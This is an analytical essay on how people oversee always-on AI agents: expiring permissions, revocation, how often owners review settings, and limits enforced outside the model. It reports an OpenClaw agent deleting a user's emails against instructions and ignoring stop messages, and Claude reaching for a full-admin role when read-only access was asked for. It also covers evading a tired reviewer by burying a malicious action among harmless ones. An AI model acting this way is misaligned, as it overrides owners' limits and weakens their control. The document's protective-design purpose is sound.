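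Frequent renewals can also become a habitual click. A question every 90 days should wear people down much less than the daily warnings in Vance and colleagues' app-store experiment, at least if they use only a few apps. But a customer who opens a budgeting app to check a balance will probably tap "yes" to any prompt that appears first. We can't judge how carefully customers decide from the loss figures, which count people who failed to renew, not people who considered the question and refused.

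This habit matters less for apps people have forgotten. Someone who never opens an app won't tap "yes" in it, so the connection ends. It matters more when a customer still uses an app but no longer wants one of its connections, such as one to an old joint account, and renews them all together.

A bank or app could interrupt fewer people by checking its own records, as Medicaid does for automatic renewals. It would require renewal only after a period of disuse, as Android does with app permissions. Under this rule, many of the people who came back to FDATA's firm wouldn't have been interrupted. The rule wouldn't work for a business owner who never opens the accounting program, unless the accountant's use also counted.

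A time limit also works poorly when the app needs the data only once. Some respondents told the EBA that a lender may need to read an account once to check whether a borrower can afford a loan, yet the connection could stay open for 180 days. The EBA answered that the law already forbids collecting more data than the service requires. If the permission ended with the loan decision, the borrower wouldn't have to rely on the lender to obey that law.

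## Personal agents that keep running

A forgotten budgeting app loses access to its user's bank data within months if the consent is set to expire. A personal agent can do far more than such an app when forgotten, because it may have access to its owner's email, files and website logins and keep using them between conversations.

Ding and colleagues call an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on what it has kept from earlier sessions. This includes an agent that runs once a day and acts on a permission from last month. The definition excludes a program that runs nonstop but keeps nothing between requests.

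OpenClaw made such agents popular in early 2026. It is a free, open-source program that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Its documentation describes a "heartbeat" that by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing. In September, OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots. Shipper (2026) compared them in *Vibe Check* to OpenClaw and to Muse, Meta's personal agent. Many people will encounter a simpler version, a scheduled task that an ordinary assistant repeats at a set time.

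### What the owner of a dot decides

According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the owner connects apps, gives the dot a goal and chooses what it can do on its own. The dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, so it may draw on things the owner mentioned long ago for another purpose. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says owners can also write Custom Rules to set preferences about the dot's actions.

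Each dot runs on its own computer in the cloud, so it keeps working when its owner closes their laptop. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reported at the launch that a dot can reach more than 4,000 apps. When it has no task, it looks for ways to help, and during that time it can read the owner's apps but can't send messages or change anything. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

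The read-only limit suits an inattentive owner, because the dot can't send a bad email through a connection that doesn't allow sending. But the limit applies only when the dot has no task, so it wouldn't cover a responsibility the owner assigned in September and has since forgotten. For that kind of work, actions that could affect the owner's accounts or share information first go through auto-review, a check like the model reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent.

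Since 2 December, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with the owner's saved logins. The owner approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). If the login comes from 1Password, a password manager, the AI model never sees the password, but the dot can still use the account.

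The website therefore decides how long this standing permission lasts. A bank may end a session after a few idle minutes, while a shop may keep a customer signed in for months. Some sites also extend a session each time someone uses it, so a dot that visits every day could keep renewing its own access.

An owner can open a dot's cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing, and the dot also sends progress updates and questions. The updates reach owners who would never open the computer. However, the dot writes them itself, so an owner who reads nothing else depends on the dot's own account of its work.

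The owner can pause a dot at any time, and OpenAI's monitoring system can pause or stop one over a safety concern. Both controls remain available even if the owner stops paying attention. If an owner ignores a dot for three months, an invoice that needs approval will wait, but the dot can keep reading the inbox and doing whatever else the owner has already allowed.

Dots quickly became widely available. They launched on 29 September for the more expensive plans, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide could use them. Companies on the Enterprise plan got them by default from 18 November unless an administrator opted out. Each employee still has to create a dot before an agent can access their email, but if an administrator missed the notice, employees could do this without the administrator ever having made a decision.

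### Tasks set to "Never end"

A scheduled task requires less from its owner than a dot does. The owner writes an instruction and picks a time or an event, such as an incoming message, to trigger it. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* shows a reminder about a mother's birthday set to "Never end".

That setting is sensible for a birthday, but on a daily summary of a work inbox it would keep the summaries coming after the owner had moved to another project. Tasks that respond to events may be easier to forget, because the owner doesn't expect output from them at a regular time. How often they run also depends on other people. If a mailing list suddenly becomes busy, a task that responds to each message will run more often, even though the owner hasn't changed anything.

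The owner can edit, pause or delete a task from its conversation or from a page that lists all scheduled tasks, and can choose how notifications arrive. An owner who has muted notifications has to remember that the page exists.

Agents differ in what they can do unattended. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent asks the user to confirm high-impact actions and, on certain sites, requires the user to supervise it in a "watch mode". Watch mode is unusual because the agent's permission to act depends on the user's attention. It is poorly suited to tasks that run overnight, which is probably why OpenAI reserves it for certain sites.

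### The inbox that Summer Yue tried to save

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directed alignment work at Meta's AI laboratory, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails against her instructions. She had asked it to suggest what to delete or archive in her inbox, and to wait for her approval before acting. When she told it from her phone to stop, it kept going, so she ran to the Mac mini where it was running and stopped it there.

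Yue blamed the size of the inbox. She had been using the workflow on a small test inbox, where it worked well. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which removed her instruction to wait.

A model chooses each step by reading its context window, which holds the owner's messages, the results of earlier steps and anything else the software puts there. When the window fills up, the software replaces older text with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary includes "the user wants to clean up the inbox" but omits "wait for approval", the model will choose its next step based on a request that no longer contains that condition.

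Even if the instruction had survived, it would not have been an enforced limit. It was text that the model usually followed, and the email account would accept a deletion from the agent whether or not Yue had approved it. An enforced limit works outside the model, so it holds even if the model loses the instruction. For example, Yue could have connected the account with permission to read but not delete, or the software could have held every deletion until she pressed a button.

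Her messages from the phone had the same weakness, since they only gave the model more text to read. An agent in the middle of a long job may not read a new message until it finishes a step, or may not treat it as a reason to stop. Ending the program on the Mac mini worked because it didn't depend on how the model responded.

Yue was far more attentive than most owners will be. She was watching, understood what was happening and reacted at once, but the agent still deleted some of her mail before she could stop it. An owner who was asleep would have found out in the morning. Her good experience with the test inbox was also a less reliable guide than it seemed, because the real inbox was much larger.

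After the incident, Yue posted the agent's reply, in which it acknowledged breaking her instruction and said it had saved a rule to its memory about getting approval first. A saved note lasts longer than a message in a conversation because the software can reload it in each session. But the note is still only text for the model to read, and it would not prevent the account from accepting another deletion.

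All of this comes from Yue's own posts, including her diagnosis that compaction was the cause. A single case can't show how often agents lose instructions this way.

### Counting neglected agents

There is little direct evidence that owners neglect their agents. The numbers that seem most relevant come from security companies that scan the internet for publicly reachable OpenClaw installations. Censys counted about 21,000 at the end of January 2026, and SecurityScorecard counted more than 40,000 in February, including thousands with known security flaws.

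An exposed installation shows that someone made a configuration mistake or didn't understand the risk, not that they have stopped using the agent. Censys found about 1,000 exposed installations and, less than a week later, 21,000. Most of them were therefore only days old, and their owners had hardly had time to forget them.

Outdated versions are also weak evidence of neglect. An owner may message an agent every day and never install an update, while a fully updated agent may be sending summaries to a chat that nobody opens. Scans also miss agents behind an ordinary home router, where many forgotten ones could be. Scans record an address and sometimes a version number, but measuring neglect would require the date when the owner last gave an instruction, read a result or opened the settings. Vendors of cloud agents could get that date from their own records.

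Some organisations may have no reliable process for switching agents off. In 2024, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 818 IT and security professionals about the credentials that software uses to log in to other software. Only 20% said their organisation had a formal process for retiring and revoking API keys, the long passwords that programs commonly use. Astrix Security, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for managing such credentials and stood to benefit from a worrying result. The survey also predates most workplace agents, and an organisation without a formal process may still revoke keys informally. But agents rely on the same kinds of key, so an organisation that can't reliably retire a key will struggle to retire an agent that holds several.

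Shared agents may be harder to retire than personal ones. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and shares, and that keep running in the cloud when the team isn't working. If the person who built one leaves the company, the others may know how to ask it for a report but not which accounts it can access, and each may assume that a colleague is checking it.

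### How authority builds up

An owner rarely gives an agent all its power at once. A household agent may start with an inbox, a calendar and a small spending limit. After a year it might have a dozen saved approvals, logins to several shops, a long memory and some helper agents, even though its owner never decided to trust it with all of that.

Saved approvals accumulate as they do in coding agents, where people click "don't ask again" to finish the job at hand. Account-wide permission defaults can add to them. OpenAI says ChatGPT users can set these defaults before connecting a particular app, so a relaxed choice made in March could govern an app connected in October. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored credential may also keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse.

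An agent's memory is a less obvious source of authority. A stored preference can fill in details of an action, such as which card to charge, without the owner being told. A procedure that worked once can run again in a situation it no longer fits. Ding and colleagues also cite research on how routine interactions can gradually make an agent less likely to stop for confirmation. Suppose an owner answers three hotel requests with "fine, go ahead", and the agent records that its owner is happy for it to book hotels. If the software enforces an approval step for bookings, the agent still needs approval. If the rule about asking is only text, the agent weighs the note against the rule, and no settings page shows the owner which one it follows.

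Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a job, make authority harder to trace. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of authority that runs from a person to the organisation that set up the agent, then to the main agent, its sub-agents and finally the outside service that acts. In a well-designed system, each handover passes on less authority than the one before. For example, a sub-agent that only compares train times shouldn't have access to the payment card. But sub-agents can have their own memories and credentials, so their authority can drift from what was originally granted.

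After reviewing 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues concluded that few documented deployments reliably let people trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They name limiting combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems. For example, an agent with permission to read a calendar and post to a neighbourhood group could tell the neighbourhood when the house will be empty, even though each permission is modest on its own. A settings page that lists permissions one by one would not show this risk.

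Researchers have studied what agents remember more than what their memories allow them to do. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works, of which 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, only 72 with authority, and 66 with forgetting. A few works included a way to roll back an agent's state, but none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

The survey covers only part of the literature, and a different search would have given different totals. However, most of its search rounds targeted subjects such as authority, deletion and rollback, so the low counts probably don't come from overlooking those subjects. The share of works that touched on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in the incomplete figures for 2026. These are counts of research papers, and products may have controls that no paper describes.

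### Short-lived permissions under a long-lived one

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes one remedy, a system called AgentBound that splits a standing permission into two levels. The owner signs a long-lived permission that names the agent, the most it may do, how often it runs and a fixed end date. The agent can't act on this permission directly. Each time a run is due, the system uses it to issue a temporary permission for that run, with a narrower scope and its own expiry time.

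The system also fetches the owner's current rules before each run, so a changed rule applies from the next run without the owner having to authorise the agent again. For example, an owner can stop the agent from issuing refunds by changing one rule. If a rule requires human approval, the action waits until someone approves it.

Temporary permissions limit how long a thief can use stolen credentials. If a task runs weekly for a year and each permission lasts an hour, the agent holds a working permission for 52 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.6% of the time. A thief who copied one would have at most an hour to use it.

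One-hour permissions do little to protect an owner who forgets about a task, because the system automatically issues the next one until a fixed end date. If the end date is a year away and the owner loses interest after three months, the task will still run about 39 more times. The protection for an inattentive owner therefore depends almost entirely on how far away the end date is.

Like the time limit on a bank-data consent, the end date applies no matter how active the agent is, so it can cut off a useful service as easily as a forgotten one.

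AgentBound also produces a signed record of each decision, which identifies the permission and the version of the rules that allowed the action. These records could help an owner or a court reconstruct what happened, but only after somebody has noticed a problem. Kaul and colleagues have described how to test the system but have not yet published results. AgentBound works only if every important action passes through it, so an agent that could reach a website by another route would escape it.

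### Why revoking a permission may not stop the work

An owner who notices a problem and withdraws a permission may expect the agent to stop. With OpenClaw on a Mac mini, ending the program stopped the deletions, but an agent that has passed work to other computers is harder to stop.

Suppose an agent reserves a hotel room on Monday and schedules the payment for midnight. That evening the owner cancels the task, revokes the agent's access and sees that the agent has shut down. The charge can still go through at midnight, because the payment service has already accepted the agent's instruction and may not check again whether the agent has permission.

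Each of the owner's steps worked, but none stopped the payment. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why. Under two common standards for connecting agents, a cancellation is a request that the other system tries to carry out, and confirmation of the cancellation doesn't prove that the underlying work has stopped. Revoking a credential disables it, but may not disable another credential that the agent had already used it to obtain. Shutting down a program ends only that program.

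Cancelling everything connected to the agent can be wrong too. If a couple shares a booking agent and one partner withdraws permission, the system shouldn't cancel a trip the other has arranged. But if the agent keeps running for the second partner, it could also finish the job the first wanted stopped. The system has to record whose permission each task depends on.

Zhu and Wang's solution first marks the permission as retired, so nobody can issue new work under it. Every service that could carry out an action then blocks anything that still relies on the old permission. Finally, the system accounts for each message in transit between services, because two queues can both look empty while a message travels from one to the other. It then reports to the owner that the permission can cause no further actions, that it still can, or that the answer is unknown. A service that fails to reply counts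 as unknown.

In the tests, an action that was already scheduled still went through in all three runs that only cancelled the task or only retired the permission. The four runs with a barrier at the receiving end blocked it, including one in which the system had restarted. The tests were scripted and used no real outside services, so they show that the method can work but not that hotels, banks and email providers would adopt it. If a provider offered no barrier, expiry date or reliable way to check on pending work, the owner couldn't tell whether an action might still go through.

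The method doesn't reverse anything either. If the payment service had taken the money before its barrier was in place, the owner would have to ask the hotel for a refund.

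## How often people will review an agent

Stopping an agent's leftover work helps only owners who decide to withdraw a permission. It is unclear how many do, because no vendor appears to have published how often owners revisit their agents' settings. Any estimate has to rely on evidence about people who delegated other things, and on the few studies of people answering an agent's prompts.

| Source | What people could review | Prompted? | Period | Result | Closeness to an AI agent |
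|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decision Lab | Default pension fund in Sweden | No | A year | About 2% moved | Low: no daily output |
| Chicago Booth | Pension funds in a scandal | By the news | Three months | 32% left | Low: no daily output |
| Einav and colleagues | Subscriptions | No | A month | 18% made a decision | Medium: a regular charge |
| Balash and colleagues | Apps linked to a Google account | No | A year | 18% said they looked | High: similar access |
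| Almuhimedi and colleagues | Phone permissions, after a message about their use | Yes | One message | 14% led to a restriction | High: similar access |
| FDATA and others | Bank-data consents | Yes | 90 days | 35% to 87% renewed | High: a standing permission |
| Ancker and colleagues | Drug alerts | Yes | One alert | Under 1% accepted | Medium: frequent requests |
| Akhawe and Felt | Browser malware warnings | Yes | One warning | 77% to 93% turned back | Medium: rare and accurate |
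| Vance and colleagues | Risky phone apps | Yes | End of three weeks | 55% refused | Medium: a known rule |
| Anthropic | A dangerous command from a coding agent | Yes | One prompt | 13.6% refused | Very high: a real agent |

These percentages count different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The 2% leaves out Swedish savers who checked their fund and kept it, while the 18% includes Google users who checked and changed nothing. Only the figures for risky apps and dangerous commands show how often people catch a bad request, because in those studies the researchers knew which requests people should have refused.

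The prompted results range from under 1% to 93%, so we can predict little about what an owner will catch from the fact that an agent will ask. The unprompted results also vary widely. Subscribers made about as many decisions in a month as the number of checks Google users reported making in a year, perhaps because subscriptions keep appearing on card statements.

### A formula for bad settings

Suppose an agent has one bad setting, such as permission to spend $50 without asking, which its owner no longer wants. Let h be the share of owners who open the settings in a given month, r the share of those who read the relevant entry, and a the share of those readers who change it. The chance that an owner fixes the setting within n months is

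1 − (1 − hra)^n

The product hra is the chance of a fix in one month, so (1 − hra)^n is the chance that the setting is still unfixed after n months. If h is 2%, r is 50% and a is 30%, the monthly chance of a fix is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.003. The chance of a fix within twelve months is then 1 − 0.997^12, or about 3.5%. Within five years it is 16.5%, and owners would take about 19 years to fix half of all bad settings.

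The low and high values below come partly from the cases and partly from guesswork.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the settings in a month (h) | 0.6% | 2% | 18% |
| Read the relevant entry (r) | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Change it (a) | 15% | 30% | 43% |
| Bad settings fixed within a year | 0.3% | 3.5% | 51% |

The low value of h is based on Google's My Activity page, which about 7% of users visited for the first time each year. At the middle value, about 22% of owners open their settings at least once a year, slightly more than the 18% of people in Balash and colleagues' survey who said they reviewed their linked apps monthly or yearly. The high value is the rate at which American subscribers made real decisions.

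All three values of r are assumptions, as are the low and middle values of a. The high a is the share of people who wanted to remove at least one linked app after seeing a few of them, though wanting to remove an app isn't the same as removing it. The phone study gives a rough check on the middle case. There, 53 messages led people to open the permission manager and 17 led to a restriction, so r × a was about 32%. The middle case sets r × a lower, at 15%, because those volunteers had just read how often their apps used the data, and most owners who open a settings page will not have.

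Nobody has measured h, r or a for the owners of AI agents. The most uncertainty comes from h, because its high value is 30 times its low one, while r and a each vary about threefold. If a vendor published how many owners open the settings page each month, that figure alone would narrow the estimate more than a careful study of how owners read the page.

Two of the cases allow a check on the whole product. Swedish savers left the default fund at about 0.17% a month, between the low and middle cases. But many had no reason to leave, so those whose fund was wrong for them may have left faster. In the subscription model, an attentive customer always cancels an unwanted service, so 18% is already the monthly chance of a fix and doesn't need to be multiplied by r and a. At that rate, owners would fix 91% of bad settings within a year, which seems far too high for a permission that never appears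 on a bill.

### Why the average misleads

The formula treats every owner alike. Two vendors with 1,000 customers each could both count about 20 visitors to their settings a month, even if their customers behave very differently. At the first, every customer might have a 2% chance of opening the settings in any month. At the second, 20 customers might check every month and the other 980 never.

After five years, about 70% of the first vendor's customers have opened their settings at least once, compared with 2% of the second's. With r and a at their middle values, customers have fixed 16.5% of bad settings at the first vendor and 2% at the second. If some owners are consistently more attentive than others, using the average owner in the formula overstates how many bad settings get fixed, because the most attentive owners soon fix what is wrong and their later visits fix nothing more.

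The two vendors also need different remedies. If a clearer settings page doubled r × a, the first vendor's five-year figure would rise from 16.5% to about 30%. The second vendor's figure would stay at 2%, because the page would reach only people who already check every month. Its other customers need a prompt to check their settings, or protection that doesn't depend on them.

Some people seem to be much more inert than others. Miller and colleagues estimate that 35% to 55% of newspaper readers were not inert at all, while each of the others had an 81% to 85% chance of failing to cancel an unwanted subscription in any given month. Few of the inert readers put off cancelling forever, though, since all the extra full-price subscribers that automatic renewal had produced eventually cancelled. In the Google survey, 24% of people with linked apps said they never reviewed them.

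The card data suggest that vendors would find it difficult to identify neglectful owners in advance. Einav and colleagues found no meaningful differences in attentiveness by the demographics of the neighbourhood where people shopped. Cardholders who had taken cash advances were less attentive, but they made up only 1.4% of the sample.

The researchers also looked at people who subscribed to two of the services, to see whether attentiveness depended on the person or the service. For two pairs of services, these people were about equally attentive to both, as would be expected if attentiveness were a personal trait. For two other pairs, their attentiveness differed between the services as much as it did for other subscribers. An agent's owner may therefore neglect it even if they read every card statement.

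### Steady inattention or fading interest

Owners may check rarely from the start, or they may check at first and then lose interest. A survival curve, which shows the share of bad settings that remain after each month, can help distinguish these patterns. If every owner has the same constant chance of fixing a bad setting, owners will fix the same fraction of the remaining settings every month. If interest fades, that fraction will shrink over time.

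A mix of attentive and inattentive people also flattens the curve, even if nobody's attention changes. Suppose 100 people want to cancel a subscription. 54 cancel immediately, and each of the other 46 has a 15% chance of cancelling in any month. About 61 people cancel in the first month, but only about 6 of the remaining 39 cancel in the second. The monthly rate falls from 61% to 15% because the attentive people have already cancelled.

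Researchers can separate the two explanations only with repeated observations of the same people or an event that makes everyone decide. Card replacement is such an event, and it came at 6, 12 or 18 months for different subscribers in the card data. The resulting waves of cancellations were of similar size at all three points. If attention had faded, unwanted subscriptions would have piled up and the later waves would have been larger. Letting attention change with time since sign-up also made little difference to the model's results.

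This favours steady inattention, but attention could have faded somewhat. Einav and colleagues measured each wave as a share of the original subscribers. At a loss of about two percentage points a month, only about two-thirds of them would remain by month 18, so a wave of the same size would be a larger share of those left.

A steadily low cancellation rate is especially easy to mistake for loyalty. At the service with the least attentive subscribers, hardly anyone left in ordinary months, but more than 30% left when their payment cards changed. An agent vendor could similarly misread a low number of revoked permissions as a sign that users approve of them.

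The Swedish figures are weak evidence that savers' interest faded. Most of the savers who left the default by 2016 did so in the first decade, but even if they had left at a constant rate over the sixteen years, about two-thirds would have left in the first ten.

The best time for a reminder depends on when owners stop paying attention. If their interest fades, a reminder in the second week will mostly reach people who are still paying attention, so a later one would do more good. If they are inattentive from the start, an early reminder is better because it leaves less time for harm.

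### Will agents get more attention than pensions?

People correct an arrangement faster when they can see what they lose by keeping it. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) examines a retirement plan that enrolled new employees at a contribution of 12% of income, far above other defaults. The employer matched only contributions above 12%, so the default probably suited few people. After twelve months, 25% of employees had not opted out, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults.

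At a constant rate, that means about 11% of the remaining employees opted out each month, compared with just under 6% in the other plans. An agent that wastes its owner's money or embarrasses them in front of colleagues also does visible harm, so its owner may react as quickly. But a quarter of employees still hadn't opted out after a year, even with a large deduction from every paycheck.

Owners also come back when an agent stops working. Einav and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Denmark's competition authority, which found that subscribers were 70% more likely to cancel after a rejected payment. An expired login could similarly remind an owner that an agent exists, but the owner may just log in again without looking at the agent's other permissions.

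But an agent can overreach and still produce exactly the result its owner wanted, which makes review less likely. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch. Without that check, the person would probably have got working billing access and had no reason to look further.

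*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" choices silently widen what an agent may do, so its powers can also grow between reviews. An agent's owner may have a growing list of permissions to remember, unlike a pension saver with a single arrangement, and r will probably fall as the list gets longer.

Newspaper readers who accepted automatic renewal were up to 30% more likely than readers overall to be inert, meaning that they tend to leave arrangements as they are. If agent owners who click "always allow" are also more inert than owners overall, surveys of all owners will overstate how often this group reviews the permissions it has granted.

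The visible results of an agent's work therefore justify a higher h for some permissions but not others. Owners might notice an agent's spending about as often as they notice a subscription charge, but notice its access to old email only about as often as they check Google's activity log. A single review rate for the whole agent would hide this difference, and the permission that owners neglect could be the more dangerous one.

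### Ranges for three kinds of agent

The ranges below keep r at 50% and a at 30%, and vary how often owners open the settings. They are estimates of unprompted review and exclude harms that an owner stops by answering a prompt.

| Situation | Owners who open the settings in a month | Bad settings fixed within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent used at a desk | 2% to 18% | 3.5% to 28% |
| Scheduled personal agent | 0.6% to 5% | 1% to 9% |
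| Agent inside a firm | Depends on the firm's process | 4% to 16% |

A programmer is often present while a coding agent works. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it. That figure is measured, but the 2% to 18% range is an assumption, because someone can use the tool all day without listing its saved rules. The share of users with a saved allow rule is growing, so more people are saving a first rule than deleting their last one. This suggests the true figure is in the lower half of the range.

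Programmers also get many chances to refuse a bad action. In the best measurements available, paid testers caught a single dangerous command 5% to 17% of the time, depending on how many prompts they had already answered. But catching a command doesn't fix the setting that led to it.

For a scheduled personal agent, the low end assumes that owners review the agent as often as people review Google's activity log. The high end, 5% a month, would mean that almost half of owners open the settings within a year. This is a guess, which assumes that people who read the agent's results sometimes also check its permissions. None of the cases directly supports a rate that high.

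When such an agent asks permission, its owner may do better than the coding testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who approved every action by hand blocked about 60% of overreach, though only in a short simulation. A reasonable range for the chance that an owner blocks a given overreaching request is about 14% to 60%, with the lower figure more likely when the owner is busy. Neither figure comes from people answering requests from their own personal agents.

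Firms differ in how often they review their agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's 2024 survey, 20% of respondents said their organisation had a formal process for retiring API keys. Suppose the same share of firms reviews its agents between one and four times a year, and each review has a 15% chance of fixing a bad setting. Those firms would fix 15% to 48% of their bad settings within a year. If the other 80% behave like owners of personal agents, the average across all firms would be 4% to 16%.

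Only the 20% figure was measured, and it is for keys rather than agents. Few firms match the average. A company that assigns a named person to a quarterly review could do much better than 48%, since reading the entries would be that person's job.

A firm's settings can also affect many people at once. According to Anthropic, Garner Health used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A mistake in such a setting affects hundreds of people until an administrator corrects it for everyone. For firms, whether someone fixes mistakes in the few central settings therefore matters more than the share of bad settings fixed overall.

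### The records that would replace the estimate

Vendors have published a lot about how people use coding agents. Anthropic has reported how often users approve prompts, reject plans, interrupt the agent and save allow rules. It also reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May included an action that auto mode blocked. None of these figures shows how many users opened their list of saved rules or how many rules they removed.

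Anthropic's figure of 20 hours a week appears in a study of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That averages 1.7 sessions per person, which is too few to show how most individuals' habits changed.

Vendors probably have the records needed to measure how often users review an agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner found that most of the five commercial agents they examined let users edit or revoke permissions, so vendors could count how often users do so. For each permission, a vendor would need the date the user granted it, each date the user viewed it, and the date of any change. The vendor should separately count visits that follow an email or notice, because a reminder campaign could otherwise look like a rise in unprompted review.

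The vendor could use those dates to draw a survival curve for each kind of permission. It should also publish how visits are spread across owners, such as the share who haven't opened the settings in a year, because the same monthly total could come from 20 regular visitors or 1,000 occasional ones.

Surveys can cover what the logs miss, such as whether someone read a page or just passed through it. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) surveyed owners of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about how much of their agent's activity they personally reviewed, how often they made changes meant to affect its behaviour, and how confident they were that they knew what to adjust. Researchers could ask owners of household agents the same questions, but they should compare the answers with the logs, because people forget what they have connected.

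Logs and surveys still wouldn't show how many untouched permissions are unwanted. To estimate this, a vendor could run an experiment modelled on card replacement, picking permissions at random after 3, 6 or 12 months and asking their owners whether to keep them. Nobody would lose a service they relied on if access continued when an owner didn't answer. The share of owners who said "no" would give a rough minimum for the share of permissions that people no longer wanted but hadn't removed.

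## Which oversight designs still work when nobody looks

If the estimates for scheduled personal agents are right, owners will fix only 1% to 9% of bad settings within a year. Designers can prepare for the settings that go unfixed by asking what protection would remain if the agent stayed the same but the owner's chance of looking fell towards zero.

Let L be the harm a bad setting would do if nothing stopped it, b the share of that harm the system blocks by itself, q the chance that the owner looks in time, and s the chance that an owner who looks stops the harm. Then

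remaining loss = L × (1 − b) × (1 − q × s)

Suppose an unstopped harm causes a loss (L) of $1,000, the system blocks no harms on its own (b = 0), and owners who look stop the harm 90% of the time. The average loss is $550 if half of owners look (q = 0.5) and $982 if one in fifty does. When nobody looks, q is zero and the average loss is L × (1 − b), so a design helps only if it reduces L or increases b.

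### Designs that need someone to notice

An approval prompt does not protect an owner who clicks "allow" without reading. If the owner never answers and the agent waits, the prompt blocks good and bad actions alike. It therefore matters a great deal how the system handles unanswered requests. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations that deploy agents, recommends refusing an action by default when the human supervisors are unreachable.

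Logs and summaries are cheap to produce, but they prevent nothing if nobody reads them.

An undo period delays an action so that the owner can cancel it. If an owner has a 2% chance of opening the app on any given day, a 24-hour hold on payments gives them a 2% chance of seeing a bad one in time. A week's hold raises that to about 13% but delays every good payment by a week. If the owner never opens the app, the bad payment still goes through after the hold.

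### Why asking less can catch more

Designers may be tempted to make up for weak reviews by asking about more actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how this can backfire. The simulated reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous request depends on how many requests, ℓ, have arrived so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, and reliability then falls by 0.02 with each extra request. It is 0.5 at the 50th request and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th.

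Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, with a few dangerous ones spread evenly among them. A reviewer who sees all 100 catches about 56% of the dangerous ones. Now suppose a filter approves the 50 requests that look safest and sends the other 50 to the reviewer. The reviewer is less tired and catches 87% of the dangerous requests among those 50. Even if the filter wrongly approves 10% of the dangerous requests, the reviewer catches 78% of all the dangerous requests the agent made.

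This works only if the filter is good at recognising harmless requests. If it approved 50 requests at random, half of the dangerous ones would run without review, and the reviewer would catch only about 44% of all dangerous requests. In this example, asking the reviewer about fewer requests is better as long as the filter approves fewer than about 36% of the dangerous ones.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the system let through the least danger when it referred 64% of actions to the reviewer. It let through 42% of the danger at that rate, compared with 57% when it referred everything. With a capacity of 50, it did best when it referred 72% of actions, letting through 22% of the danger, compared with 39% when it referred everything.

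An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When the system referred 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, the attack succeeded around 80% of the time against either system.

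Turan assumed the reliability curve rather than measuring it on real people. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, whereas the students in Vance and colleagues' app-store experiment regained some caution after a day without warnings. Even early in a session, Anthropic's paid testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, which is worse than Turan's exhausted reviewer. Even with fewer prompts, they would therefore still have missed most of the dangerous commands.

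It is also hard to say which requests are harmless. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. A filter that suits one owner may let through actions that another would have refused.

### Limits that hold without the owner

A restrictive default keeps a permission off until the owner turns it on. It protects people who never open the settings, though the agent can do less on its first day. A single "always allow" clicked in a hurry can undo this protection for years, and the vendor can change the default.

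A spending cap still works when nobody is checking if it limits total spending. A limit of $50 per purchase still allows any number of $49 purchases. The bank or payment service should enforce the cap, because a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions can be lost, as Summer Yue's instruction to wait apparently was.

IMDA describes a strict version at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits and keeps salaries and bank details away from the agent, so the agent can't leak them. But someone has to set the limits again every month.

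Isolation confines an agent to its own accounts or computer, so that its mistakes can't spread. IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data, and recommends giving it separate credentials. By default, the drug company MSD confines outside vendors' agents to those vendors' own platforms. Isolation doesn't protect the data already inside, and because an isolated agent can't do jobs that need access to anything outside, people will be tempted to connect another account.

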